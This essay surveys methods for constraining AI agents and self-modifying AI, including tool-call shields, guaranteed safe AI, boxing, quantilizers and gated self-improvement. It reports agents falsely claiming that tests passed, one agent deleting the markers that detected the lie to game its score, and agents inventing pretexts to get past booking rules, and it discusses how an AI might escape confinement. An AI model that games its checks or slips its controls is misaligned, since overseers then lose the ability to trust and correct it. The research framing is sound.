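An agent built on a language model acts mostly through tool calls, which are requests to other programs to search, book, pay or delete something. Developers can train the model to avoid harmful calls, but *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) notes that training makes such calls less likely without ruling them out. Several groups have therefore put fixed rules between the model and its tools.

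In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) built a shield for agents that have to follow a written manual. Their running example is a manual for booking business trips, which requires the agent to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and there is no economy seat. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason and tried to book business class, or never booked anything.

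Before any agent starts work, a language model translates the manual into temporal logic. An algorithm turns the result into a game, as with the water tank, and marks the tool calls that would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. A separate solver checks the details of each call, such as the class of the ticket. If the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago before checking the distance, the shield blocks the call and returns a message with the rule and the missing step. Engineers with access to the model's word-by-word output can also have the shield set the probability of forbidden calls to zero as the model writes.

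Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded at a task in all five of five attempts. These are some of their results with the shield that sends messages:

| Agent | Rules | No shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Airline | 34% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Retail | 23% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 | Bank | 0% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 | Healthcare | 87% | 92% |

The gains for Haiku and Qwen are within the margin of error. Some of the remaining failures happen because the agent keeps proposing blocked calls and never finishes its task, not because it breaks a rule. Blocking can even make an agent less useful. On another set of tasks, the open-weight model Gemma 4 succeeded 51% of the time without a guard and 28% with a guard model that judged its calls. With MENTOR, which also suggests what to do next, it succeeded 72% of the time.

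This shield offers weaker guarantees than the one for the water tank. The language model that translates the manual can make mistakes. A second model writes test cases to catch them, but Anand and colleagues acknowledge that passing these tests doesn't prove the translation correct. Another language model converts the task and the tools' outputs into the terms the rules use, such as whether the trip is urgent, and it can also be wrong. The shield covers only tool calls, so an agent can still write something false or manipulative to a person.

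*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that shields are hard to apply to language-model agents because a shield needs an environment model and a specification it can check, and these agents typically have neither. A shield can stop an agent from deleting a database because someone can describe that action in advance, but nobody can write a similar rule against confident wrong answers.

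Other work tries to make the rules more complete or the guarantees stronger. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026) converts written instructions into formal permissions, and a separate program checks each action against them before it is carried out. On a medical benchmark, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones.

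*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) limits how information can flow through an agent, for instance so that text from an untrusted web page can't determine who receives a payment. Its main theorem, checked in the proof assistant Lean, covers every program in a small programming language, including agents that generate and run new code. This is close to what is needed to restrict a self-modifying AI, since the guarantee doesn't depend on which program the agent writes next. But the new program has to run in that language, and the theorem covers information flow, not harm in general.

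### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes three components for extending such guarantees to AI systems that could endanger everyone. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Before an output can take effect, a verifier must prove that it meets the specification according to the model, or at least put a reliable bound on the probability that it doesn't.

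The verifier doesn't depend on how the AI was built or whether anyone understands it, so the same verifier could check a successor. A more capable successor might make the scheme more useful, because it could find harder proofs. As with Yudkowsky's proof checker, people don't need to trust whatever finds the proofs, and the checker can be a few hundred lines of code written by humans.

Most of the criticism concerns the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the real world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that proofs will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats any time soon. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance lander, whose engineers had guarantees that its software would run as designed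 but none that it would land safely on Mars.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which may be enough for the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The model lists a range of things a person might do, and the verifier checks the plan against all of them. The five-cell example already does this with "right", which could move the robot one or two cells. But a range wide enough to cover everything people might do could leave very few plans that the verifier can approve.

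Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans to harm people, then accurate world models must be possible. That seems right, but the AI's own model could be accurate without people being able to read or check it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may trade off against interpretability.

If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has approved for n steps will stay safe with probability at least

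(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Yudkowsky's worry about repeated modifications rests on the same formula, with modifications instead of time steps. If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a second, the guarantee falls to about 92% after a day and 7% after a month. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it has to pass verification again or stop. That makes the proofs easier, but it reduces the accumulated risk only if people find and correct errors in the model along the way.

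They also want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what actually happens, and a simple backup controller that takes over if the two diverge. In one version of this design, the verifier checks only that over the next few steps the backup could still bring the system to safety, so it doesn't have to prove that the AI's whole plan is safe. Any state from which the backup can do so belongs to W, so engineers can use part of the safe region without computing all of it.

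The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest test of these ideas, a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its original plan, published in 2024, was to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" of this kind. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had cancelled its work on specialised AI systems because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, and many of the abilities it needed would probably arrive without its help.

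The current director, Nora Ammann, set out the new plan in May 2026. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the £18 million meant for that work now goes to open-source tools for modelling and proof. Because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier American programme provides good evidence that verified software can work. Attackers tried for a long time to break into systems with formally verified components, including a helicopter, and the components held up. But a secure helicopter has a much simpler specification than an AI that acts freely in the world.

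### Confinement and stunting

Engineers could also restrict an AI without proving anything about its individual actions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses two ways to do this in his book *Superintelligence*. Confinement, or "boxing", minimises the AI's contact with the outside world, while stunting limits its abilities or the information it can get.

Both methods trade safety against usefulness. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book, explains that the AI has to interact with the world to be useful, and that small interactions are hard to eliminate. A capable AI can also infer a lot from very little information. Bostrom thought it would be hard to stunt an AI enough to stop it from improving itself beyond its makers' control while leaving it useful.

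One member of the reading group suggested directly limiting the AI's ability to improve itself. The AI would never see program code, and a separate system would erase any code-like structures it invented. Another member replied that understanding such structures is probably part of general intelligence, and that the AI could build a stronger mind in its data without touching its code. The second objection is the interpreter problem again. The suggestion would also rule out today's coding agents.

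As of 2026, AI models are very good at breaking into computer networks. This gives software confinement an additional weakness, because the confining software may contain the kind of flaw they are good at finding. Physical separation and a very narrow output are harder to get around.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and learns only mathematics and computer science. A commenter in *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, a 2011 LessWrong discussion, had already proposed boxing an AI so that only a proof checker could see its output. People could then use a theorem from the AI without trusting its motives. They would have to be more careful about running a program it produced, because a proof covers only the properties somebody thought to state.

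Another objection in the reading-group summary is that confinement might only delay the problem, since someone else can build an unconfined AI. But according to the same summary, a controlled AI could do enough useful work in the meantime to help people reach a more stable situation.

### Absolute constraints

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes building the limit into the AI's own decision-making. An AI with an absolute constraint will not take certain actions, such as killing people, no matter how much good it expects them to do.

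Barrington's main argument is that such a constraint is a useful failsafe against misalignment. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the makers would really want the AI to kill millions of people, and that the AI would recognise this. Suppose there is also a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the AI will wrongly decide to do it. If the AI decides to do it, the odds are 100 to 1 that it has made a mistake. The makers are better off forbidding the action, even though they might very occasionally forbid the right thing.

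A constraint may also be more robust than a convenient false belief. An AI that wants as much happiness as possible might work out that it could replace humanity with beings who turn resources into happiness more efficiently. Its makers could train it to believe that humans are worth more than any number of those beings. But the AI might find evidence against this belief or draw strange conclusions from it. For example, it might decide that human DNA is what matters and replace people with unconscious creatures that carry it. An absolute constraint can stop the AI from replacing humanity even if it believes that doing so would be better.

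But nearly everything carries some risk of killing someone, so Barrington proposes that the AI round the expected harm. If it rounds expected deaths to the nearest tenth, the figure for a drive to the supermarket is zero, and the AI can weigh the drive's ordinary benefits. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing a billion people amounts to one expected death, so the AI can't ignore it.

If an AI takes a thousand actions that each carry a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing someone, rounding sets each risk to zero, even though together they amount to one expected death. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the AI takes more risks, which requires it to keep a running total. A self-modifying AI would have to pass this total on to its successors.

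Barrington also describes a man, Ronnie, pointing a revolver with 100 chambers and one bullet at a woman, Amber. If the bullet is in chamber 1, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but many other people will die if Ronnie doesn't pull it. If the bullet is in any other chamber, pulling the trigger will only frighten Amber, and nobody else is in danger. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If he knew where the bullet was, he would never pull the trigger, because he would either kill Amber or frighten her for nothing. If he doesn't know, the expected harm is 0.01 deaths, which rounds to zero, so he pulls the trigger for the chance of saving the others.

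Barrington accepts that the rule gives inconsistent advice of this kind but denies that it makes an AI behave irrationally in a way that matters. The rule could still give an AI a reason to avoid finding out whether its action will kill someone, which is worrying in a safety rule.

Absolute constraints also lack the main advantage of a shield, because designers have to train them into the AI, and whether they work depends on what the AI is like inside. Barrington acknowledges that the designers still have to specify the duties precisely and train them in properly. This may well be easier than instilling human values as a whole, but a proof that it has worked would have to be about the AI itself.

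### Quantilizers

A shield needs a list of dangers, but in 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to limit harm without one. MIRI's *New paper* introduces her "quantilizer", which chooses good actions without looking for the best one.

The designers begin with a base distribution γ, which might describe how likely a person is to take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best of them, up to a fraction q of γ's total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to γ. With q = 0.01, this is roughly like picking at random from the best 1% of what a person might do.

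The bound on harm follows from the definition. Keeping only a fraction q of the probability makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. Write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, and c(a) for the harm that a causes, which is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base behaviour. If a person would cause a disaster once in a million choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in ten thousand. This bound holds for every possible measure of harm, so nobody has to define the disaster. It also holds for any utility function, even a badly mistaken one.

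But the bound applies to each choice separately. After ten thousand independent choices at that level of risk, the chance that none has gone wrong is about 37%. Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and MIRI notes that a lot depends on how the designers choose γ.

The choice of γ matters especially for self-modification. An AI that seeks only a good enough result might still build a successor that maximises, because that would be an effective way to get one. A quantilizer will tend to avoid this if people in its position rarely build such successors. But an AI doing research at an AI company would be imitating people whose job is to build powerful AI systems. If the base behaviour includes launching a dangerous successor once in a hundred choices, then with q = 0.01 the upper bound on the quantilizer's probability of launching one is 100%, which provides no protection.

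### The nearest permitted plan

A common objection to limits is that a strong optimiser will look for the best plan that the rules do not forbid. The 2011 LessWrong discussion describes an AI that has the goal of maximising the number of paperclips and a rule against making more than 10,000 a day. It could delete the rule or build another AI without it. It could also make giant paperclips that break up into millions of small ones, or spin the Earth so fast that a day lasts a fraction of a second.

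The first two tricks work when the AI can tamper with the rule or when the rule doesn't cover everything the AI can do. A shield's guarantee assumes that these problems have been solved, which may be hard in practice. But with the giant paperclips and the shorter day, the AI obeys the rule exactly as written, so making the rule impossible to delete wouldn't help.

Suppose an AI is choosing among a million plans, of which 1,000 are catastrophic, and a rule forbids 999 of those. An AI that picked a permitted plan at random would choose the remaining catastrophic one about once in a million times. But if that plan scores highest on the AI's goal, an AI that maximises will choose it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that treated all permitted plans as equally likely would pick at random from the top-scoring 1%, so it would choose the catastrophic plan about once in ten thousand times. How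 much protection the rule gives therefore depends on how the AI chooses among the plans it permits. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same concern about their own proposal, warning that a simple stand-in for "harm" may work well in normal situations and fail once a powerful AI is optimising against it.

One reply is to reverse the rule so that it permits only what somebody has shown to be safe. If the designers forget something, the AI then loses a harmless option instead of gaining a dangerous one. A shield does this within its world model by blocking any action that might lead outside W. An optimiser can then exploit only errors in the model or the specification. Those errors are still a serious problem, because a more capable successor will be better at finding them.

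The designers can also reduce the AI's incentive to look for loopholes. A quantilizer does this, and Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, after which it has nothing left to gain. One commenter in the 2011 discussion suggested giving the paperclip maker no credit for anything beyond ten paperclips a day, but added that the AI might still wipe out all life to make sure that nothing ever interfered with making those ten.

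Another participant thought the discussion was asking too much of safeguards, because a safeguard should be judged by how much it changes the probability of disaster, and an imperfect one can still be worth having. This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject all limits, but it does not justify relying on a written list of prohibitions to restrain a much more capable AI. The calculation above suggests that such a list might barely reduce the risk.

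### Do limits need human values?

Limits appeal to many people because they seem to avoid the problem of specifying human values. A rule such as "don't murder" looks much simpler than everything people care about. But a commenter in the 2011 discussion pointed out that an AI could obey this rule and still encase everyone in a solid block, alive but unable to interfere. People would have to forbid that too, and keep adding rules until they covered every way of making a human life go badly.

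The commenter doubted that anyone could write a complete list of prohibitions. The ancient Romans wouldn't have thought to forbid dangerous radiation, and they would have left out slavery because they practised it. The rules also couldn't be absolute, since breaking one is sometimes right, as when disabling a gunman prevents a massacre. Anyone who could write down every prohibition and exception would have written down human values, and could give those to the AI instead.

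Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They don't know how to formalise a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. But they point out that many useful specifications are much narrower. Engineers already write them for collision avoidance in robots. Others could require that a DNA synthesiser provably can't make certain pathogens, or that AI chips work only in a particular place or for a limited time.

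Somebody still has to use human values to choose these limits. The DNA synthesiser's designers know that pandemics are bad, but the synthesiser needs only to recognise the forbidden sequences. Designers can also choose a limit that is stricter than necessary, such as forbidding a whole family of sequences because a few members are dangerous. They then don't have to identify exactly what is harmful, but the limit also blocks some harmless uses and applies even in exceptional cases where the forbidden action would be right.

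A quantilizer gets its information about human values from its base distribution, without anyone having to list them. The distribution reflects what people care about because people rarely do things that they or those around them would consider terrible. This works only for situations that people have faced, so it offers little guidance on how to use abilities that no human has had.

The objection is therefore much stronger against limits on an AI that can do almost anything than against limits on a machine with one job. A self-modifying AI may start with one job and become able to do almost anything. A specification that covers every dangerous thing a DNA synthesiser can do won't be enough for a successor that also runs the laboratory, orders the supplies and advises the staff. People would have to write a new specification each time the system took on more work, and they might understand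 each new version less well than the one before.

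## The case for limiting how the AI may change itself

A safety specification can go out of date whenever an AI modifies itself to become more capable. Engineers could therefore restrict the modifications themselves. Every proposed modification would have to pass a check before it could replace the version already running.

Checking an AI's changes to itself has practical advantages over checking its actions. People often can't stop a robot's action partway through, but an edit to its code can nearly always wait a week, and engineers can try it on a copy first. If the edit is rejected, the robot keeps running a version that people already know something about. An AI also makes far fewer changes to itself than it takes actions, so people can examine each change much more closely.

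A gate that screens an AI's changes to itself can be useful even if it rejects many good ones, as long as it approves enough of them for the AI to keep improving. Designers disagree about what evidence a change should need to pass.

### Changes simple enough to analyse

In the discussion with Fallenstein, Jacob Steinhardt suggested that the AI should propose only changes that are easy to analyse. No procedure can predict what every possible program will do, but the gate only has to assess the programs the AI chooses to propose.

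Steinhardt imagined an AI that repeatedly chooses an action, updates its model of the world and computes the resulting utility. A proposed change replaces the part that chooses actions. The gate receives this new part and a description of how the world responds to actions, then divides the possible states of the world into finitely many groups. It draws an arrow from one group to another if any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. The groups and arrows are the states and transitions of a finite automaton. Because there are finitely many groups, a program can check everywhere the arrows lead and then accept or reject the change.

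For example, suppose the cake-making robot proposes a new planner, and the only danger is that its arm might come within 10 cm of the button. The gate sorts the arm's distance from the button into four pieces, one of which is "unsafe" and covers everything below 10 cm. These are the other three:

| Piece | What the new planner may do | Where the arm could be next |
|---|---|---|
| Far (60 to 100 cm) | Move up to 30 cm closer | Far or middle |
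| Middle (25 to 60 cm) | Move up to 10 cm either way | Far, middle or near |
| Near (10 to 25 cm) | Move 5 to 20 cm away | Middle or near |

No arrow leads to "unsafe". Every real movement of the arm follows one of the arrows, so an arm that starts in the far piece will never come within 10 cm of the button, and the gate accepts the planner.

The arrows may also include moves that the arm will never make, so the gate sometimes rejects a safe planner. Suppose another planner moves the arm exactly 20 cm closer if it is at least 25 cm away, and otherwise pulls it back 60 cm. Starting at 95 cm, the arm stops at 75, 55, 35 and 15 cm, returns to 75 cm and repeats this forever. But the middle piece includes 26 cm, from which a 20 cm step would end at 6 cm, so the gate draws an arrow to "unsafe" and rejects the planner. An engineer could fix this by giving each of the five stopping distances its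 own piece. The rejection is reasonable, though, if the arm is imprecise, because if each 20 cm step is a millimetre too long, the errors add up until a step ends too close to the button.

An algorithm that computes a shield does a similar calculation. But a shield blocks an untrusted planner's individual moves as it runs, whereas Steinhardt's gate checks the planner before it runs.

Steinhardt's own example tested for improvement, not safety. Write uₙ for the utility after n steps with the old program and vₙ for the utility with the new one. The gate accepts the change if there is some N such that

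vₙ > uₙ for every n > N.

This condition sets no limit on what happens in the first N steps, so the gate would need a safety condition as well.

These methods work well on ordinary software but less well on a planner that nobody can summarise. If the planner is a large language model, an engineer can't rule out particular moves by reading its weights, so the gate would have to draw arrows from every piece to every other piece and reject the planner. An AI restricted to analysable changes could still improve its sorting methods, schedules and simple controllers, but it might have to leave unchanged the model that provides most of its ability.

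### Small changes, rated by experience

Steunebrink's three objections to proof concerned its idealised assumptions, Löb's theorem and the search for provable improvements. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) adds that a system might optimise itself perfectly for a utility function that was flawed from the start. This is a notable concession, since Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine.

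In their alternative, experience-based AI, the system's knowledge consists of many tiny pieces called granules. Each granule can predict what will happen or suggest a step towards a goal. People write a small starting set, the seed. After a failed prediction or an unexpected success, the system adds granules that would explain the event. A new granule starts with very low confidence, so the system uses it to make predictions but not to choose actions. If the predictions keep coming true, the system gradually begins to act on the granule. If they don't, the system eventually deletes the granule, possibly before it has ever affected behaviour.

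*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017), a set of slides for a talk, lists requirements that self-modifications should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. Evidence that a change was good comes from what happens after the system makes it.

This design avoids all three complaints. The system doesn't need a complete set of axioms about the world, and it doesn't have to prove that a successor is trustworthy. It also finds candidate changes easily, because each one is an attempt to explain something that has just happened.

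However, a granule that predicts well isn't necessarily safe to act on. Suppose the oven light goes off whenever a cake is done. The robot adds a granule that links the two, and the granule predicts correctly a hundred times. The robot may then use the granule in reverse and switch off the light to get a finished cake. Here the only harm is an undercooked cake, but the same mistake could be serious elsewhere.

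Steunebrink and colleagues distinguish between preserving the system's useful knowledge and making sure that its actions respect people's constraints. Rating granules over time helps preserve the knowledge, but the researchers rely on teaching and testing to make the system's actions respect the constraints.

The teachers set goals and constraints, which they can revise as they learn more. The system cannot modify the routines that generate its subgoals. The teachers also stress-test the system with tasks that bring it close to breaking a constraint. For instance, they might ask the robot to hurry to fetch a tin from beside the button, using a dummy button at first so that failure does no harm. They then make the task harder and watch how the robot fails. They get some warning if its performance declines gradually, but not if it collapses suddenly, unless the robot reports beforehand that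 it is losing confidence.

Depending on the results, the teachers move on, teach the material again or start over with a new plan. Kumar reports that this approach makes teachers more responsible than programmers for how the AI turns out, and that it requires a lot of in-person work with the machine.

Reversing a change to the AI doesn't undo harm the change has already caused. The robot can delete the granule that led it to press the button, but that won't bring back the puppy. Adding knowledge can also do harm. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that as skills accumulate over successive versions, a system may get worse at finding the right skill and at doing its tasks.

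Steunebrink also thinks the teaching has to stabilise the AI's values before the AI can stop people from switching it off. He argues that a controller must be at least as powerful as whatever it controls, so AIs much more powerful than humans will have to control themselves. His premise is too strong as a general rule, since a person can switch off a machine far stronger than they are. But if Steunebrink is right about very powerful AIs, his method restricts an AI mainly while it is growing up. After that, people have to rely on the values it has learned, and their only evidence about those values is a series of tests.

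Engineers can also phase in changes to more ordinary software. Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, suggests running a new component slowly at first, or installing it in only a few copies of the system, while some older copies continue unchanged. The old versions then have time to react if something goes wrong, and people can reason more easily about a small difference than a large one. Bukatin acknowledges that if the new version is already smarter than everything else and has bad properties, running it may reveal them too late.

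### Fixed judges for changing programs

AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed letting an AI change nearly everything except the parts that decide which changes to keep. In *GOLEM* (2014), he argues informally that such a system may be able to preserve its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. He described those parts in an earlier sketch, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), named after a friend's comparison of the outside judge to a parent who keeps reminding a child of its original goals.

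| Part | What it does | Can the system replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating program | Chooses the AI's actions | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for better programs | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely a candidate program is to lead to each possible future | Yes |
| Tester | Checks how well a predictor would have done on the system's recorded past | No |
| Goal evaluator | Scores each possible future | No |
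| Metaprogram | Decides which programs to install | No |

The searcher supplies candidate operating programs. For each candidate P, the predictor estimates the probability of every possible future W, and the goal evaluator gives that future a score G(W). The metaprogram installs the candidate with the highest expected score,

Σ Pr(W | P) G(W).

A commenter in the discussion between Steinhardt and Fallenstein recommended this design as an alternative to working on the Löbian obstacle. The system tests its successors in simulation, so it never has to prove anything about them.

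Suppose the goal evaluator gives a good cake 10 points, a mediocre cake 4 and a dead puppy −1,000. The current program always makes mediocre cakes, so its expected score is 4. A candidate program makes good cakes but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing the puppy. Its expected score is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, so the metaprogram installs it. If a dead puppy scored −10,000, the candidate's expected score would be −0.01 and the robot would keep its old program. The fixed parts guarantee that the same goal evaluator scores every change, but the puppy's safety depends on the scores the designers chose.

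This approach also depends on the predictor, and testing predictors against past events can favour the wrong one. Suppose the robot has made 100 cakes without an accident, although each carried a one-in-a-thousand risk. One predictor correctly includes this risk, and another leaves it out. If the tester scores each predictor by the probability it gave to what happened, the correct one gets 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, and the other gets 1. The system will rank the wrong predictor higher until the first accident.

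In Goertzel's sketch, one of the system's goals is to preserve this architecture. Goertzel conjectured that one could then prove the architecture would last, as long as the goal evaluator works and nobody tampers with the hardware, but did not finish the proof. Goertzel thinks a fixed goal is probably not that hard to preserve under these restrictions. It is much harder to build an evaluator that updates the goal as the world changes while keeping its spirit. A second evaluator could supervise the first, but it would need supervision too, so the chain would have to end with something other than an evaluator, such as a person.

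Goertzel was still working on the problem in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), looking for systems that can upgrade themselves in unforeseen ways while preserving certain critical features.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Engineers can test a successor instead of predicting how it will perform. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests on programming problems. They considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool can confuse a coding agent whose model learned to work differently, even if the tool seems certain to help.

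The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, built on a language model with frozen weights. The agent studies the logs of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent tries ten programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Stronger agents attempt more tasks, up to 200 on one of the benchmarks. The system then picks another agent from the archive to modify, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.

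After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other things, the agents had learned to replace specific passages of a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The gains carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search. With that model, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

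Two comparisons suggest that both the self-modification and the archive helped. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon levelled off. When the system kept only the latest working agent, one bad change made later improvements harder.

The archive's rule for admitting agents is very permissive, which also helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that line. A bad agent in the archive wastes little more than computing time, because it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to anything outside. But a rule this permissive would be reckless for deciding which agents to release.

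Zhang and colleagues also set time limits, confined the changes to the agent's own Python code, and had people monitor the agents and their edits. The archive lets people trace where every change came from and go back to an earlier version. The researchers found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

However, one agent did cheat on a test in a separate experiment. The underlying model sometimes wrote that tests had passed when it had not run any, and Zhang and colleagues wanted the agents to fix this. To detect these false claims, they had the agent's code add special markers to its record whenever it actually used a tool, and checked whether the model's own text imitated those markers. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The best agent that had made real progress scored 1.67, so choosing the highest scorer would have selected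 the agent that cheated.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and such cheating was more common when the code was visible. But hiding the code wasn't enough, because the check depended on markers that the agent produced. Protecting the checking code doesn't make the result reliable if an AI can edit the evidence that the check uses.

Later systems search differently or allow more of the search process to be changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive whole family lines of agents are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent, like Hyperagents, can rewrite its own method of improvement.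 Pu and colleagues warn that when a system can also revise its evaluation criteria, a higher score may only mean that the score now measures something else. They also cite a case in which the scores used to accept changes rose while an outside measure of correctness fell.

### A protected core

Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) similarly protected the acceptance criteria for a simulated robot arm that rearranges objects on a table.

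A language model controls the arm. The system can change only a short guide that the model reads, which contains rules about how to act and facts about the robot. It can't change the model, the gate, the safety condition, the limit on requests to the model or the tasks that measure its progress.

Another language model reads the records of failed attempts and proposes a new guide. A fixed program then checks the guide. A rule may not contain numbers, name objects or tell the robot to skip a check, and every number in a fact must come from a measurement that the fact cites. If the guide passes, the robot tries 24 tasks, three times each with the old guide and three times each with the new one. The system keeps the new guide if the robot has at least three more successes and no more unsafe attempts with it than with the old one. An attempt is unsafe if any part of the arm or gripper touches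 the table.

Yang and Xu then tested the robot on kinds of task that the improvement procedure had not used. Without a learned guide, the robot succeeded in 42 of 99 attempts. An early version of the procedure produced no accepted guide, but in five runs of later versions, the final guides added 18 to 42 successes. Yang and Xu had redesigned the procedure between some of these runs, partly in response to the results, so they did six more runs without changing it. Four of these produced guides that added at least 24 successes, and the other two produced no accepted guide.

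Under a simpler procedure that kept every new guide without a gate, the robot's successes fell from 42 to 24. The guides had started to include advice about particular practice tasks. This supports using a gate, although the simpler procedure also lacked some other features.

The robot mostly learned to fit more movements into each request, which helped because it was allowed only 14 requests per task. The benefit depended on the model. When Yang and Xu gave one of the guides to a different model, that model succeeded 13 times with the guide and 21 times without it. A change that passed the gate may therefore need retesting whenever another part of the system changes.

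The safety results were less encouraging. On the unseen tasks, the arm touched the table in seven attempts, all with improved guides. This may be partly because the improved robot ran out of requests less often and so picked up and put down more objects. In all seven cases, the back of one finger, which sits 12 mm below the gripper's tip, touched the table first. The robot's tools report only the position of the tip. The gate kept out guessed numbers, but it also kept out any fact about this finger, because no tool could measure it.

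Yang and Xu recommend that the software that moves the arm refuse any command that would bring the gripper too low, and that the AI be unable to change this limit. This amounts to adding a simple shield to the protected core. It would solve the problem with the finger, but only because the designers now know about that problem.

Yang and Xu also let the system rewrite its instructions for improving the guide. At first, the system filled them with advice about this robot, and no rewrite passed the gate. Yang and Xu then added a rule that the instructions must apply to any robot, and one rewrite passed. In three new runs, guides written using the new instructions led to 229 successes in 297 attempts on one set of unseen tasks, compared with 166 for the original instructions. With only three runs for each set of instructions, the difference could be due to chance.

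Before these runs, Yang and Xu had decided not to claim safe recursive improvement if the new instructions led to more unsafe attempts than the original ones. The new instructions led to two, both brief contacts with a table, and the original ones led to none, so they did not make the claim. Two accidents are weak evidence that the new instructions are more dangerous. But this shows why people should fix acceptance criteria in advance, since it would have been easy to excuse such brief contacts afterwards.

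### How much testing is enough?

Suppose a new version of an AI fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all N tests is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N. If an AI passes all N tests, its developers can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/N.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
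|---|---|
| 72 | About 4% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | One in a thousand |
| 3 million | One in a million |
| 3 billion | One in a billion |

The gate for the robot arm tested each guide on 72 attempts. One accepted guide later led to two unsafe attempts out of 198, or about 1%. A guide with a true unsafe rate of 1% has an almost 50% chance of producing no unsafe attempts in 72.

The robot's attempts took about 52 seconds on average. At that speed, three billion attempts would take nearly 5,000 years on one machine, or about six months on 10,000 machines. If one attempt failed, the bound would rise to about 4.7/N, and the engineers would need 4.7 billion attempts. They would also have to repeat the testing after each change, and the small risks from many changes would add up.

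A gate also becomes less reliable the more attempts a system can make to pass it. Yang and Xu estimate that a guide with no real effect has about a 28% chance of passing their test for improvement, which they made lenient because they measured the final results on other tasks. If a system proposed ten useless guides, each with an independent 28% chance, at least one would pass 96% of the time. Dangerous changes can pass a safety test in the same way, so engineers need stricter tests for systems that propose more changes.

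The bound also doesn't solve Yudkowsky's problem of context change, because it holds only while the AI faces situations like those in the tests.

Steinhardt pointed out that some ways of establishing a probability are better than running many independent trials. Suppose an analysis proves that the robot can press the button only if its arm starts a move within 30 cm of it, and that at most one move in a thousand starts that close. Engineers can then test only those moves. If three million of them produce no failures, the failure rate for those moves is at most one in a million, so the overall rate is at most one in a billion. Without the analysis, engineers would need three billion tests. A finite automaton of the kind Steinhardt described could help to prove where failures are possible. For a change to the weights of a large language model, engineers rarely have a comparable way to rule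 out most situations in advance, so they would need all three billion tests.

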